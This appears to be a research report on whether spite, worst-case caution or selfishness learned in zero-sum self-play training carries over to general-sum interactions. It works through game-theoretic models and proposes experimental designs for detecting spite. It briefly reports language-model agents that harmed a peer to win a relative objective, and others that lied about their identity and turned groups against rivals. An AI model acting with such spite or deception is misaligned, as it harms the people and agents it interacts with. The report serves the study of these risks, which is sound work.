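# Whether dispositions learned in zero-sum training carry over to general-sum interactions

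## Kinds of games, self-play, and what carrying over would mean

Developers have trained many of the best-known game-playing AI systems in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, Go and poker. Some now train language models the same way. In most settings where people want to use AI, however, both sides can gain or both can lose, as with two drivers at a junction or a buyer and a seller. This report is about what a system carries over from such contests to these other settings. It may carry over only skill, or it may also keep ways of treating others that worked in the contests but do harm elsewhere.

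*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. It classes two questions on this topic as largely unanswered: whether agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results, and whether any such effect lasts outside training.

### Four kinds of game

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which two or more players each choose an action, and the combination of actions determines each player's numerical payoff. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do. In matching pennies, the usual small example, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

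| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to a fixed total, which need not be zero. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, matching pennies is a constant-sum game with a total of 1.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Alice: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

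The essay *Zero sum is a misnomer* gives an example in which only Bob's payoffs are doubled. The total is no longer constant, but the game is still the same because Bob's preferences haven't changed. A two-player game is a pure contest when the players have opposite preferences, so a training set-up can be a pure contest even if the designer's rewards don't sum to zero.

The other extreme is the common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. An example is two drivers heading towards each other in a country with no traffic rules.

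| | Second driver: left | Second driver: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

They have no conflict of interest at all. Their only difficulty is landing on the same side.

In a general-sum game, the players' total payoff depends on what they do, so they can gain or lose together. Common-payoff games are general-sum, but most general-sum games mix shared and opposed interests. The prisoner's dilemma is a famous example. In the version in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two suspects each lie or confess, and the payoffs are years in jail, written here as negative numbers.

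| | Second suspect lies | Second suspect confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First suspect lies** | −2, −2 | −8, −1 |
| **First suspect confesses** | −1, −8 | −7, −7 |

Confessing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve fourteen years in total instead of the four they would serve if both stayed silent. General-sum games like this, where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all do, are called social dilemmas.

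Pure contests are a small share of possible games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, drew 1,000 two-player, two-action games at random and found that very few were close to constant-sum.

Adding a third player changes the picture even when the total stays fixed. Hughes and colleagues describe a game called Matching, in which three players divide a prize of 1. Each picks action A or B. If all three pick the same action, each gets a third. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the two who matched get half each. Now suppose the third player stubbornly picks A every time. The other two face this table:

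| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
| **First player: B** | 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

If two allies both move to B, they get half each and the stubborn player gets nothing. But a player who moves alone becomes the odd one out and gets nothing, while staying with A is never worse and sometimes better. The pair therefore has to trust each other, even though the game's total payoff is fixed. In simulations, two learning agents facing the stubborn player ended up staying with A, each collecting a third, unless they started out already allied. Hughes and colleagues found a dilemma like the one in Matching in 54% of the three-player games they sampled.

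When a game has three or more players, knowing that it is zero-sum reveals very little about whether any of them have reason to cooperate. Any game becomes zero-sum if we add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff brings the total to zero. Adding this bystander to the prisoner's dilemma makes it a three-player zero-sum game, but the two suspects have exactly as much reason to cooperate as before. Training on two-player zero-sum games therefore gives an agent quite different experience from training on many-player ones, and evidence about many-player training is of little use for predicting the effects of two-player training.

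### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, chooses an action according to its policy (its rule for choosing), and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with or against copies of itself, often including older versions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this is convenient in symmetric two-player contests because one policy can play both sides, with the board turned round for the second, so single-agent methods work with little change. The opponent also improves as fast as the learner. In zero-sum games where both players see everything, self-play can provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In general-sum games it has no such guarantee and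 can cycle among strategies without settling.

Self-play and zero-sum reward are often used together, but either can be used without the other. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used self-play to train language models on social dilemmas, which are not zero-sum. They drew some opponents from the model's earlier versions so that it would not become good only at beating its latest version. An odd habit in a trained agent could come from self-play, which determines who its partner is, or from the payoffs, which determine whether it gains from its partner's loss.

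### Five things an agent might take out of training

A disposition is a tendency to treat others in a certain way that also appears in situations unlike those of training. Hammond and colleagues liken dispositions to character traits, largely independent of an agent's current goal, and distinguish them from capabilities. They illustrate the difference with a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which groups of language models played a repeated social dilemma over many generations. The models had similar capabilities at the start, but Claude models cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, while GPT-4 models began near 70% and declined, and Gemini models were often below 60%.

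An agent leaving zero-sum training could carry over dispositions, capabilities or both. In the following invented game, different dispositions lead to different choices. The agent picks a row and its partner, a stranger, picks a column, and they play only once.

| Agent's choice | Partner: left | Partner: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Take** | 6, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Give** | 5, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **Play safe** | 3, 4 | 3, 3 |
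| **Harm** | 2, −3 | 2, −4 |

Left is better for the partner in every row, so the agent has good reason to expect it.

Skill is the least worrying thing that could carry over. An agent that has learned to plan ahead and reason about opponents will work out that its partner will play left, and will do better at whatever it is trying to do. If skill has carried over, the agent will score higher on new tasks, including tasks with no opponent. Those scores don't show how the agent treats others.

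A convention is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only with partners who share it. Two copies of a driving agent may learn to keep left and never crash, then meet an agent that learned to keep right. Researchers can detect this problem through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Scores are high with training partners and collapse with strangers, though the game is the same. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) built a test suite on the same principle, with more than 250 scenarios that place trained agents among unfamiliar players in a familiar environment. They also propose measuring how the trained agents affect the unfamiliar players' scores. This measure is useful, but a drop in those scores isn't evidence of hostility, because agents with mismatched conventions can hurt each other unintentionally, as when two cars collide because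 each swerved the wrong way.

Worst-case caution means acting as if the other player will do whatever hurts the agent most, even when that player has no reason to. In the table it leads to *play safe*, which guarantees 3, while *take* and *give* risk 0. This is sound in a pure contest, where the other player is trying to hurt the agent, but it forgoes gains with an ordinary partner. A test for it is to replace the partner with a machine that always plays left. A cautious agent that understands the swap should move to a row with a higher payoff, because it no longer has to guard against a harmful choice.

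Self-interest leads to *take* because the agent cares only about its own payoff. Pechoucek (2010) explains in *Introduction to Game Theory from Multi-Agent System Perspective* that calling agents self-interested does not mean that they want to harm others. A self-interested agent confesses in the prisoner's dilemma, and it won't give up a point to help or hurt its partner.

That leaves spite, the willingness to accept a lower payoff in order to lower another's, as an end in itself. Only spite gives an agent reason to choose *harm*. That row gives the agent one point less than *play safe* whichever column the partner picks, so no belief about the partner, however pessimistic, makes it a sensible choice for an agent that cares only about its own score.

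In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton use a slightly wider definition of spite. They call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hatred of particular groups, but not punishment as a means to an end, such as deterring cheating. They also suggest that training on many zero-sum games could push agents towards spite, since in such games lowering the other's reward is as good as raising one's own. This hypothesis is behind much of the worry about the subject, but it is a conjecture about what training might select for, and they offer no experiment to support it.

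### What a clean test needs

Showing that zero-sum training in particular leaves such a mark on an agent takes four things.

The first is a comparison agent, trained equally hard on games that are not zero-sum. Without one, any change might come from reinforcement learning in general. Piche and colleagues, for example, found that ordinary reinforcement learning led several open language models to play greedily in three social dilemmas, even though the training included no zero-sum games. Comparing the trained model with its own starting point can't separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of training itself. The best comparison tasks would build the same abilities as the zero-sum games. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing zero-sum games with such tasks to prevent spite, and the same replacement would serve as an experimental control.

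The agent must also face a new game. If it behaves ruthlessly in the contest it was trained on, it has only learned that contest. Pairing it with new partners in the old game, as in Melting Pot, is good for finding conventions but keeps the payoffs the same. For a language model, the game must also be new relative to what it has read, which probably includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues removed that game's name and relabelled its two actions A and B.

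The third is an option to harm the other player at a cost to oneself. Confessing in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't qualify, because it benefits the player who confesses. Economists already have suitable games, and *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* presents two meta-analyses of experiments with them. In the joy-of-destruction game from Abbink and Sadrieh's *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), two people each receive some money and decide at the same time how much of the other's to destroy. Destroying it brings no material gain, punishes no wrong and reduces no inequality. According to the paper's abstract, players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when they could hide behind random losses. When their choices were open, destruction soon died away, which the experimenters attribute to fear of retaliation, as quoted in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty*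 (2016). An agent that refrains from harm while its partner can retaliate may therefore still be spiteful.

Destroying money in that game costs the destroyer nothing, so a proper test of spite should add a cost. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), each token a person spent removed five from the target, so 20 tokens, half the spender's endowment, could wipe out a bonus of 100. But the targets had earned their bonus by looking up a language model's answers, and the design was meant to elicit disapproval of that. Provocation is also a problem in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), where models could spend 6 points to remove 30 from a partner, but only after giving that partner 50 points and getting nothing back, which makes the spending punishment. A test of spite has to offer the option without provocation, and with no later rounds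 in which a reputation for toughness might help.

Last, the experimenter has to check that the agent understood the new payoffs. One of the language models in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, played a prisoner's dilemma in Vietnamese with the penalties scaled down to a tenth, and apparently tried to make the penalties as large as possible. Judged by scores alone, such a mistake could look like malice. An agent that has just come from zero-sum training is especially likely to make a related mistake and assume that the new game is also about outscoring the other player. The experimenter can easily check a language model's understanding by asking what each player would get in each cell, or by offering it the same payoffs with no other player. A small network that only outputs moves can show that it has grasped the new payoffs only by practising on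 them, and enough practice may train away the disposition being tested.

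## Why zero-sum training cannot tell winning from harming

An agent that excels at a two-player zero-sum game might care only about its own score, or it might also want the other player to suffer, or even wish the other player moderately well. All of these motives lead to the same moves. The training reward depends only on the moves, so it can't favour one motive over another.

### The same moves from different motives

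Economists often describe how much a player cares about others with a single weight. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, took a player's own payoff and added the other player's payoff multiplied by a coefficient. He called players with a positive coefficient altruistic and those with a negative one spiteful. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, uses the same form. Here it is easier to flip the sign, so that a larger number means more spite. Let *u* be the agent's own payoff and *v* the other player's, and suppose the agent values

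U = u − kv.

An agent is selfish when k = 0, spiteful when k is positive, and altruistic when k is negative. At k = −0.5, for example, it values a point for the other player half as much as a point for itself.

In a two-player zero-sum game, v = −u. Substituting this gives

U = u − k(−u) = (1 + k)u.

As long as k is above −1, the factor 1 + k is positive, so U is the agent's own payoff on a different scale, and rescaling doesn't affect play. Tewolde (2021) gives the example, in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, of a player whose dollar payoffs are all multiplied by 5 and whose best responses stay the same. An agent with k = 1 cares twice as much about winning as a selfish agent but plays the same way. At k = −1, the agent values the other's payoff as highly as its own and doesn't care who wins. Below −1, it tries to lose. Levine's model rules out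 such extreme weights, so everyone in it, from the kindest to the most spiteful, would have the same best moves in a zero-sum game.

The result also holds when payoffs don't sum to zero, as long as the two players have opposite preferences. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves that any such game becomes zero-sum after a suitable rescaling. In these games v = −au + b, for some positive number a and constant b, so the agent's value becomes (1 + ak)u − bk. The last term is constant, so the only difference from the zero-sum case is that the agent stops trying to win at k = −1/a. In the version of matching pennies where Bob's payoffs are doubled, a is 2, so Alice would stop trying at k = −0.5.

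When three or more players share a fixed total payoff, training also cannot distinguish general ill will towards everyone else from a desire to win. The others' combined payoff is the total minus the agent's own, so lowering theirs is the same as raising its own. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) models altruism by adding a share of everyone's total payoff to the player's own. When the total is fixed, this adds a constant and doesn't change how the player acts.

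Many-player contests can, however, train away a grudge against one particular player, because acting on the grudge loses the agent points. Suppose three players divide 100 points, and the agent can choose between a 40–50–10 split and a 35–20–45 split, with its own share first. A selfish agent chooses the first split. An agent that subtracts k times the second player's share from its own compares 40 − 50k with 35 − 20k, so it chooses the second split and gives up five points if k is above 1/6.

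### An option to pay for harm

In a two-player zero-sum game, harming the opponent never lowers the agent's own payoff, so the agent never has to decide how much it would give up to hurt someone. It does have to decide this in a game where it can give up some of its own payoff to reduce another player's.

Suppose an agent and a stranger each have 10 points, and the agent can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the stranger's. This would leave the agent with 9 points and the stranger with 7. If the agent values each point the stranger loses at k, the trade is worth −1 + 3k to it, so it accepts only if k is above 1/3. The table compares five agents in matching pennies and in this game.

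| Agent's k | Value of a win at matching pennies | Value of a loss | Value of keeping the point | Value of paying to destroy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 15 | 12.5 | Keep |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 10 | 9 | Keep |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 8 | 7.6 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Destroy |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Destroy |

All five agents play matching pennies identically, but two of them give up some of their own payoff to destroy some of the stranger's. The agent with k = 0.2 is also spiteful, but it would need a better trade, such as giving up 1 to destroy 6. In general, an agent gives up c to destroy d when k is above c/d, so an experimenter could estimate k by varying that ratio. The experimenter could measure kindness in the same way by reversing the option, since an agent gives up 1 to give the stranger 3 only if k is below −1/3.

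The ultimatum game, which economists have long run, has this structure. One person demands a share of $10, and the other accepts or rejects the demand. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Rejecting a demand for $7 therefore means giving up $3 to deprive the other person of $7, which on the simple model takes a k above 3/7. Levine found that this model did not fit data from four countries. If people were as spiteful as the rejections implied, those making demands should have asked for much more than they did. He got a better fit by letting k depend on what a player believes about the other. In that version, a greedy demand suggests a spiteful opponent, and even a fairly altruistic person may treat such an opponent harshly. An agent's k may likewise be zero with most partners and positive with those it sees as rivals, and zero-sum training would not reveal this either.

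How well agents do together in a general-sum game can be a misleading measure of their dispositions toward each other. Milchtaich shows that when each player's best move depends on the other's, two players who care mildly about each other can end up with less than two selfish players, and players who resent each other can end up with more. Giving one agent the option to sacrifice some of its own payoff to harm a stranger avoids this problem because the stranger has no move to make.

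### What decides which goal an agent learns

If the reward fits many goals equally well, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Researchers call the general problem goal misgeneralization. An agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, one that happened to fit its training. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021), an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

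Another of their experiments is closer to the case of spite. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. It had come to treat a means as a goal. Hurting the opponent is a means to reward in zero-sum games, and an agent might come to pursue it in the same way.

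Whether zero-sum training produces a selfish agent or a spiteful one depends partly on which goal is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that use simpler features, or that pay off more often during training. Simplicity favours selfishness, which involves only the agent's own score, while spite involves the opponent's as well. But in a fighting game the opponent loses health every few seconds and the agent wins only once per match, so "damage the opponent" gets much more frequent feedback than "win". Macé and colleagues add that goals about other agents' preferences are more likely when those preferences are easy to observe. A health bar on the screen would make the opponent's preferences easier to observe.

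Chance may also affect which disposition an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a maze task that left it open whether to follow an object's colour or its shape. Changing only the random seed between training runs could change which feature the agents preferred. If the same is true of spite, a selfish agent from one zero-sum training run is weak evidence about what the next run will produce.

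A system's dispositions after zero-sum training also depend on its state beforehand. A network that starts from random weights has no earlier dispositions to retain, whereas a language model has already learned from human text, and often from further training to be helpful, before it plays any games. How long these early influences last is an open question. Macé and colleagues describe two possibilities. If training is highly path-dependent, motives that form early can persist as the final goal, so it matters whether the zero-sum games come before or after the cooperative tasks. If it isn't, the outcome depends only on the training objective and the network's built-in biases, and the order makes little difference.

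The other tasks in the training mix could more directly determine which goal a model learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training situation non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal is also a best way of pursuing the right one, so the situation never provides a signal against the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if distinguishing situations are rare enough, an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still come within training's margin of error. In their experiments with ordinary training, the wrong goal survived until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two environments and about 1% in a third. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement from moving the coin in 2% of levels. These experiments used small networks in simple games,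 so the percentages can't be applied to language models, but they suggest that a few general-sum games in a large mix may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal.

Many of the tasks that might be added to balance zero-sum training would not help. A maths problem has no other player, so k does not affect what the agent does. Common-payoff games don't help much either. In these games v = u, so the agent's value is (1 − k)u, and every agent with k below 1 has the same best play. A training mix of pure contests and pure teamwork would therefore rule out only extreme values of k. An agent with k = 0.5, which gives up its own points to destroy a stranger's, would do perfectly well at both. To separate it from a selfish agent, training needs games in which the players' interests partly conflict, and in which hurting or helping another player means giving up points.

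Small penalties can turn a contest into such a game. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and developers deduct 0.3 from a model's reward for a long stretch of extra reasoning that raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. The better chance adds only 0.2 to its expected reward, so a selfish agent wouldn't do the extra reasoning. An agent with k = 1 also values the opponent's expected loss of 0.2, for a total of 0.4, so it does the extra reasoning and its own expected reward falls by 0.1. Training would then weakly discourage spite.

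### Four routes to spite

So far the argument shows only that zero-sum training permits spite. Macé and colleagues describe four mechanisms that might produce it.

Spite can work as a commitment device. If a player is known to enjoy hurting others, they may give way out of fear. An example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
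|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the other driver is certain to go straight, a selfish agent swerves and gets 1. A spiteful agent values that outcome at 1 − 4k and a crash at 0, so it prefers to crash if k is above 1/4. It also prefers to go straight if the other driver swerves. A selfish opponent who knows this will swerve, and the spiteful agent gets 4. Training would therefore reward spite, at least against opponents who can recognise it and don't share it. Two copies of the spiteful agent would crash and get nothing, so self-play could remove the spite.

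Commitment cannot favor spite in two-player zero-sum games, because the agent's best play is the same whatever its k, so an opponent who learns its k learns nothing useful. Macé and colleagues therefore link the commitment route to general-sum games like chicken. This means that replacing zero-sum games with general-sum ones does not guarantee against spite, and a bad choice of games could make it more likely.

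Spite can also develop as a direct proxy for reward, and their worry about zero-sum games concerns this route, though they would still keep such games where safety methods such as debate need them. Their main example, however, is selecting the highest-scoring agent in a group, which creates a stronger pressure than a zero-sum game does. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of its own payoff to destroy 3 of the other player's, and developers reward it for its lead over that player. The destructive choice then raises its reward by 2, so training reinforces that choice rather than merely failing to penalise it.

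An agent can respond to a relative reward without spite. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes language-model agents whose assigned objective depended on how they did relative to a peer, and which could take an action that turned the peer's lead into their own. In one scenario, agents took this action 44 times, 43 of them when they could not get a slot they were competing for. The models harmed the peer as a means to their assigned objective. But repeatedly rewarding such behaviour in training might give a model a preference for it that persists after the relative reward is removed.

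Spite could also come from imitation. If people often retaliate when it does them no good, a model trained to copy them may learn to do the same. Hammond and colleagues point to a related bias in human data, where negotiators tend to treat the amount to be divided as fixed even when both sides could gain. A model might learn this mistake without playing a zero-sum game. Researchers who find it in a trained model would need to check whether it was there before zero-sum training.

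The last route covers other failures to generalise. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to cooperate under a threat of permanent punishment. If the threat always works, nobody carries out the punishment in training, so the agents never learn that it is excessive. After deployment, they might permanently punish the first partner who makes a mistake. Human vengefulness may have failed to generalise in a similar way. It probably evolved to deter wrongdoing, yet people in experiments take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again.

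Hammond and colleagues suggest more broadly that competitive training could select for vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders in AI systems, as they think evolution plausibly did in humans. They suggest this could happen either because developers select agents on relative performance or because agents have directly opposed objectives. The algebra above supports the first mechanism better than the second. Selection on relative performance can reward an agent for giving up its own payoff to hurt another, whereas a two-player game with opposed objectives leaves undetermined the weight an agent puts on the other's payoff. The analogy with evolution is also loose, since humans evolved in groups where they could gain from cooperation as well as conflict.

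Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence. Besides the two open questions about relative rewards and whether their effects last outside training, they ask whether any such effects survive further fine-tuning. They note that studies of language models in multi-agent settings don't usually examine the effects of different training schemes. As an exception, they cite Fu and colleagues (2023), who found that repeated play and self-critique made language models bargain more aggressively in a simple negotiation game. This result doesn't establish spite, because a self-interested negotiator would also learn to bargain harder.

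### AlphaZero and language models

Sceptics can point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go through self-play. It trained only on zero-sum games, and nobody thinks it is malicious. In an online exchange under the post *Response to nostalgebraist*, one participant argued that AlphaZero couldn't be expected to learn kindness, because it wins only when others lose. The other replied that it doesn't develop hatred or envy either. On this view, learning to predict an opponent's moves is quite different from caring about the opponent, and an agent will have kind motives only if they are built into its reward.

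This seems right about AlphaZero. For each position, its network outputs move probabilities and a single estimate of the result. The opponent's result is that same number with the sign reversed, so the program never has to represent the opponent's welfare separately, and the weight k has nothing to multiply. Nor can anyone offer AlphaZero a point for destroying three of a stranger's, because it can only choose legal moves in a board game. But that limit also makes its harmlessness poor evidence about systems that can do more.

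Unlike AlphaZero, language models can read a description of a new game, state what each player would get, and discuss what would hurt or please someone. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes language-model agents that retaliate in games, and others that lie about their identity and turn a group against their rivals. These examples demonstrate ability, and many of the games call for deception. But they show that a language model has the concepts that spite would need, so the sceptic's argument that AlphaZero lacks those concepts doesn't apply to language models.

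The sceptic can draw a better argument from the equivalence. If a language model starts out mildly altruistic, with k at −0.5 say, it can play a zero-sum game perfectly without changing its attitude. Its reward is the same whether it is altruistic or spiteful, so training doesn't push it from one towards the other. On this argument, a helpful model should come out of zero-sum training about as helpful as it went in.

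This may not protect language models completely, for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did before it won, including the reasoning it wrote. If the model happened to win after writing about crushing its opponent, training makes that sort of reasoning more likely, even though calmer reasoning would have produced the same moves. Second, the algebra covers only the choice of moves, not what else changes inside the network.

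The other reason is that some kinds of decency don't fit the formula U = u − kv. Milchtaich points out that it leaves out more sophisticated models of how people care about others, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Suppose an agent with this preference subtracts 0.5 times the gap between the two scores from its own score. It can take a certain draw, worth 0 to each player, or gamble on a 90% chance of winning 1 against a 10% chance of losing 1. The gamble is worth 0.8 to a selfish agent. For the fair-minded agent it is worth −0.2, because the gap is 2 whether it wins or loses, so it takes the draw. Training on match results would penalise that choice and push the agent to ignore fairness, at least during contests, while an agent with k = 1 would take the gamble and keep its spite. The fair-minded agent might learn to set fairness aside only in contests,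 or it might come to care less about fairness everywhere, and the training reward would also be the same in both cases.

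## Worst-case caution outside zero-sum games

An agent trained on zero-sum games can cooperate poorly even if it does not aim to harm others, because it has learned to assume that they will do whatever is worst for it.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

In matching pennies, Alice loses if Bob can predict her choice, so neither heads nor tails is safe. If she tosses her coin, she wins half the time whatever Bob does, for an average payoff of 0. No other strategy guarantees her as much. Tossing the coin is therefore her maximin strategy, the one with the highest worst-case average payoff, where a strategy can be a random mix of actions. Bob can also toss his coin, which holds Alice to an average of 0 whatever she does.

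John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers match in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Let x be the first player's mixture of actions, y the second player's, and u(x, y) the first player's average payoff. Then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y).

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the least that the second player can hold her to. By the theorem, these amounts are equal. A cautious player therefore gives up nothing against a perfect opponent, who would have held her to that amount anyway, but she does give something up against a weak one. If Bob always shows heads, Alice could win every game by matching him, but tossing her coin still earns her 0 on average.

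In a general-sum game, the equation still holds for Alice's payoffs taken alone. There is an amount she can guarantee, and Bob could hold her to it if he wanted to. But while Bob gains by holding Alice's payoff down in a zero-sum game, doing so in a general-sum game may lower his own. Alice can therefore no longer assume that the guaranteed amount is the most she could have got, so caution may now lower her payoff.

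### The stag hunt

The standard example comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to chase a hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives the two-player version these payoffs.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The worst outcome of hunting hare is 3 and the worst outcome of hunting stag is 0, so maximin play picks hare. Hunting stag some of the time lowers the guaranteed payoff. But if the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average, which is more than 3 when p is above 0.75. With a partner who hunts stag 90% of the time, the cautious agent gives up an average of 0.6 points per hunt.

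A single choice of hare doesn't prove worst-case caution, though. Skyrms points out that a player who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare would also choose hare, since stag then has an expected payoff of only 2. If that player learned that the partner nearly always hunts stag, it would switch to stag, while a worst-case player would still choose hare. An experimenter should therefore show the agent the partner's record before it chooses.

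Caution can also be self-reinforcing. If two agents both hunt hare, each does best to keep hunting hare. Skyrms describes the same problem in populations where successful strategies spread. When almost everyone hunts hare, hunting hare earns the most, so the population returns to hunting only hare. Extra self-play on the stag hunt may therefore do little for an agent that starts out cautious. Letting players choose their partners helps in Skyrms's models, because stag hunters learn to pair up with each other.

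An outside observer can mistake caution for greed. Skyrms compares two strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. One always defects. The other, called trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then retaliates.

| | Partner plays trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Agent always defects** | 7 | 5 |

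These expected totals for the agent form a stag hunt. A maximin agent always defects, because the worst case is 5 if it defects and 4 if it plays trigger. But trigger is the better choice if the partner plays it with a probability above two-thirds. A researcher who records only the defections can't tell whether the agent was exploiting its partner or guarding against it.

Caution is still different from spite. A cautious agent would refuse the earlier offer to destroy 3 of a stranger's points by giving up 1 of its own. The stranger has no move, so the agent's worst case is 10 points if it refuses and 9 if it accepts.

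But a cautious agent may harm the stranger if the stranger can act. Suppose the stranger could later take 5 points from the agent, and that paying 1 point would prevent this and also destroy 3 of the stranger's points. In the worst case, the agent now ends up with 5 points if it keeps its point and 9 if it pays, so the cautious agent pays, even if the stranger would gain nothing by taking the points. This is one reason a test for spite should give the stranger no way to act.

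### Learning rules that assume an enemy

Some learning methods have worst-case caution built in. The oldest well-known one is minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* in 1994. It modifies Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. Ordinary Q-learning values a situation by its best action. Minimax-Q also records the other player's action, o, and values a situation by the agent's best guarantee:

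V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o).

Here π is the agent's mixture of actions, and the sum is over those actions. After each move, the agent shifts its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the new situation. The calculation does not use the other player's reward.

Littman tried the method on a simple two-player football game on a four-by-five grid. He trained two agents with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. He then froze them and tested them against a player that moved at random, a hand-written program, and challengers he trained to beat each one.

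| Learning rule and training opponent | Games finished against random player | Won against random player | Won against hand-written program | Won against own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 6,500 | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 7,200 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random player | 11,300 | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 8,600 | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

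The last column shows that minimax-Q was safer. Its agents lost more often than they won against their challengers, which Littman attributes to unfinished training, but the Q-learners never won. He explains that Q-learning settles on fixed choices, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. Against the random player, though, the Q-learner that had trained against that player won about 1.7 times as many games in the same 100,000 steps as the minimax-Q agent with the same training, because it had learned to exploit a weak opponent.

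Both the benefit and the drawback apply to zero-sum games. Littman noted at the time that the zero-sum setting left no room for cooperation. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that minimax-Q will run on general-sum games but is "no longer well motivated" there. In the stag hunt, for example, a minimax-Q agent that has learned the four payoffs hunts hare however often its partner hunts stag, because the rule ignores how likely each of the partner's actions is. An ordinary Q-learner whose partner reliably hunted stag would learn to hunt stag too.

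Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, offered a choice of two rules. The foe rule is minimax. The friend rule values a situation by the best outcome that any pair of actions could produce, assuming the partner will help. In the stag hunt, a learner using the foe rule expects 3 and hunts hare, while one using the friend rule expects 4 and hunts stag. If the partner hunts stag only half the time, the learner using the friend rule averages only 2. Trusting too much also lowers payoffs with unfamiliar partners in cooperative games.

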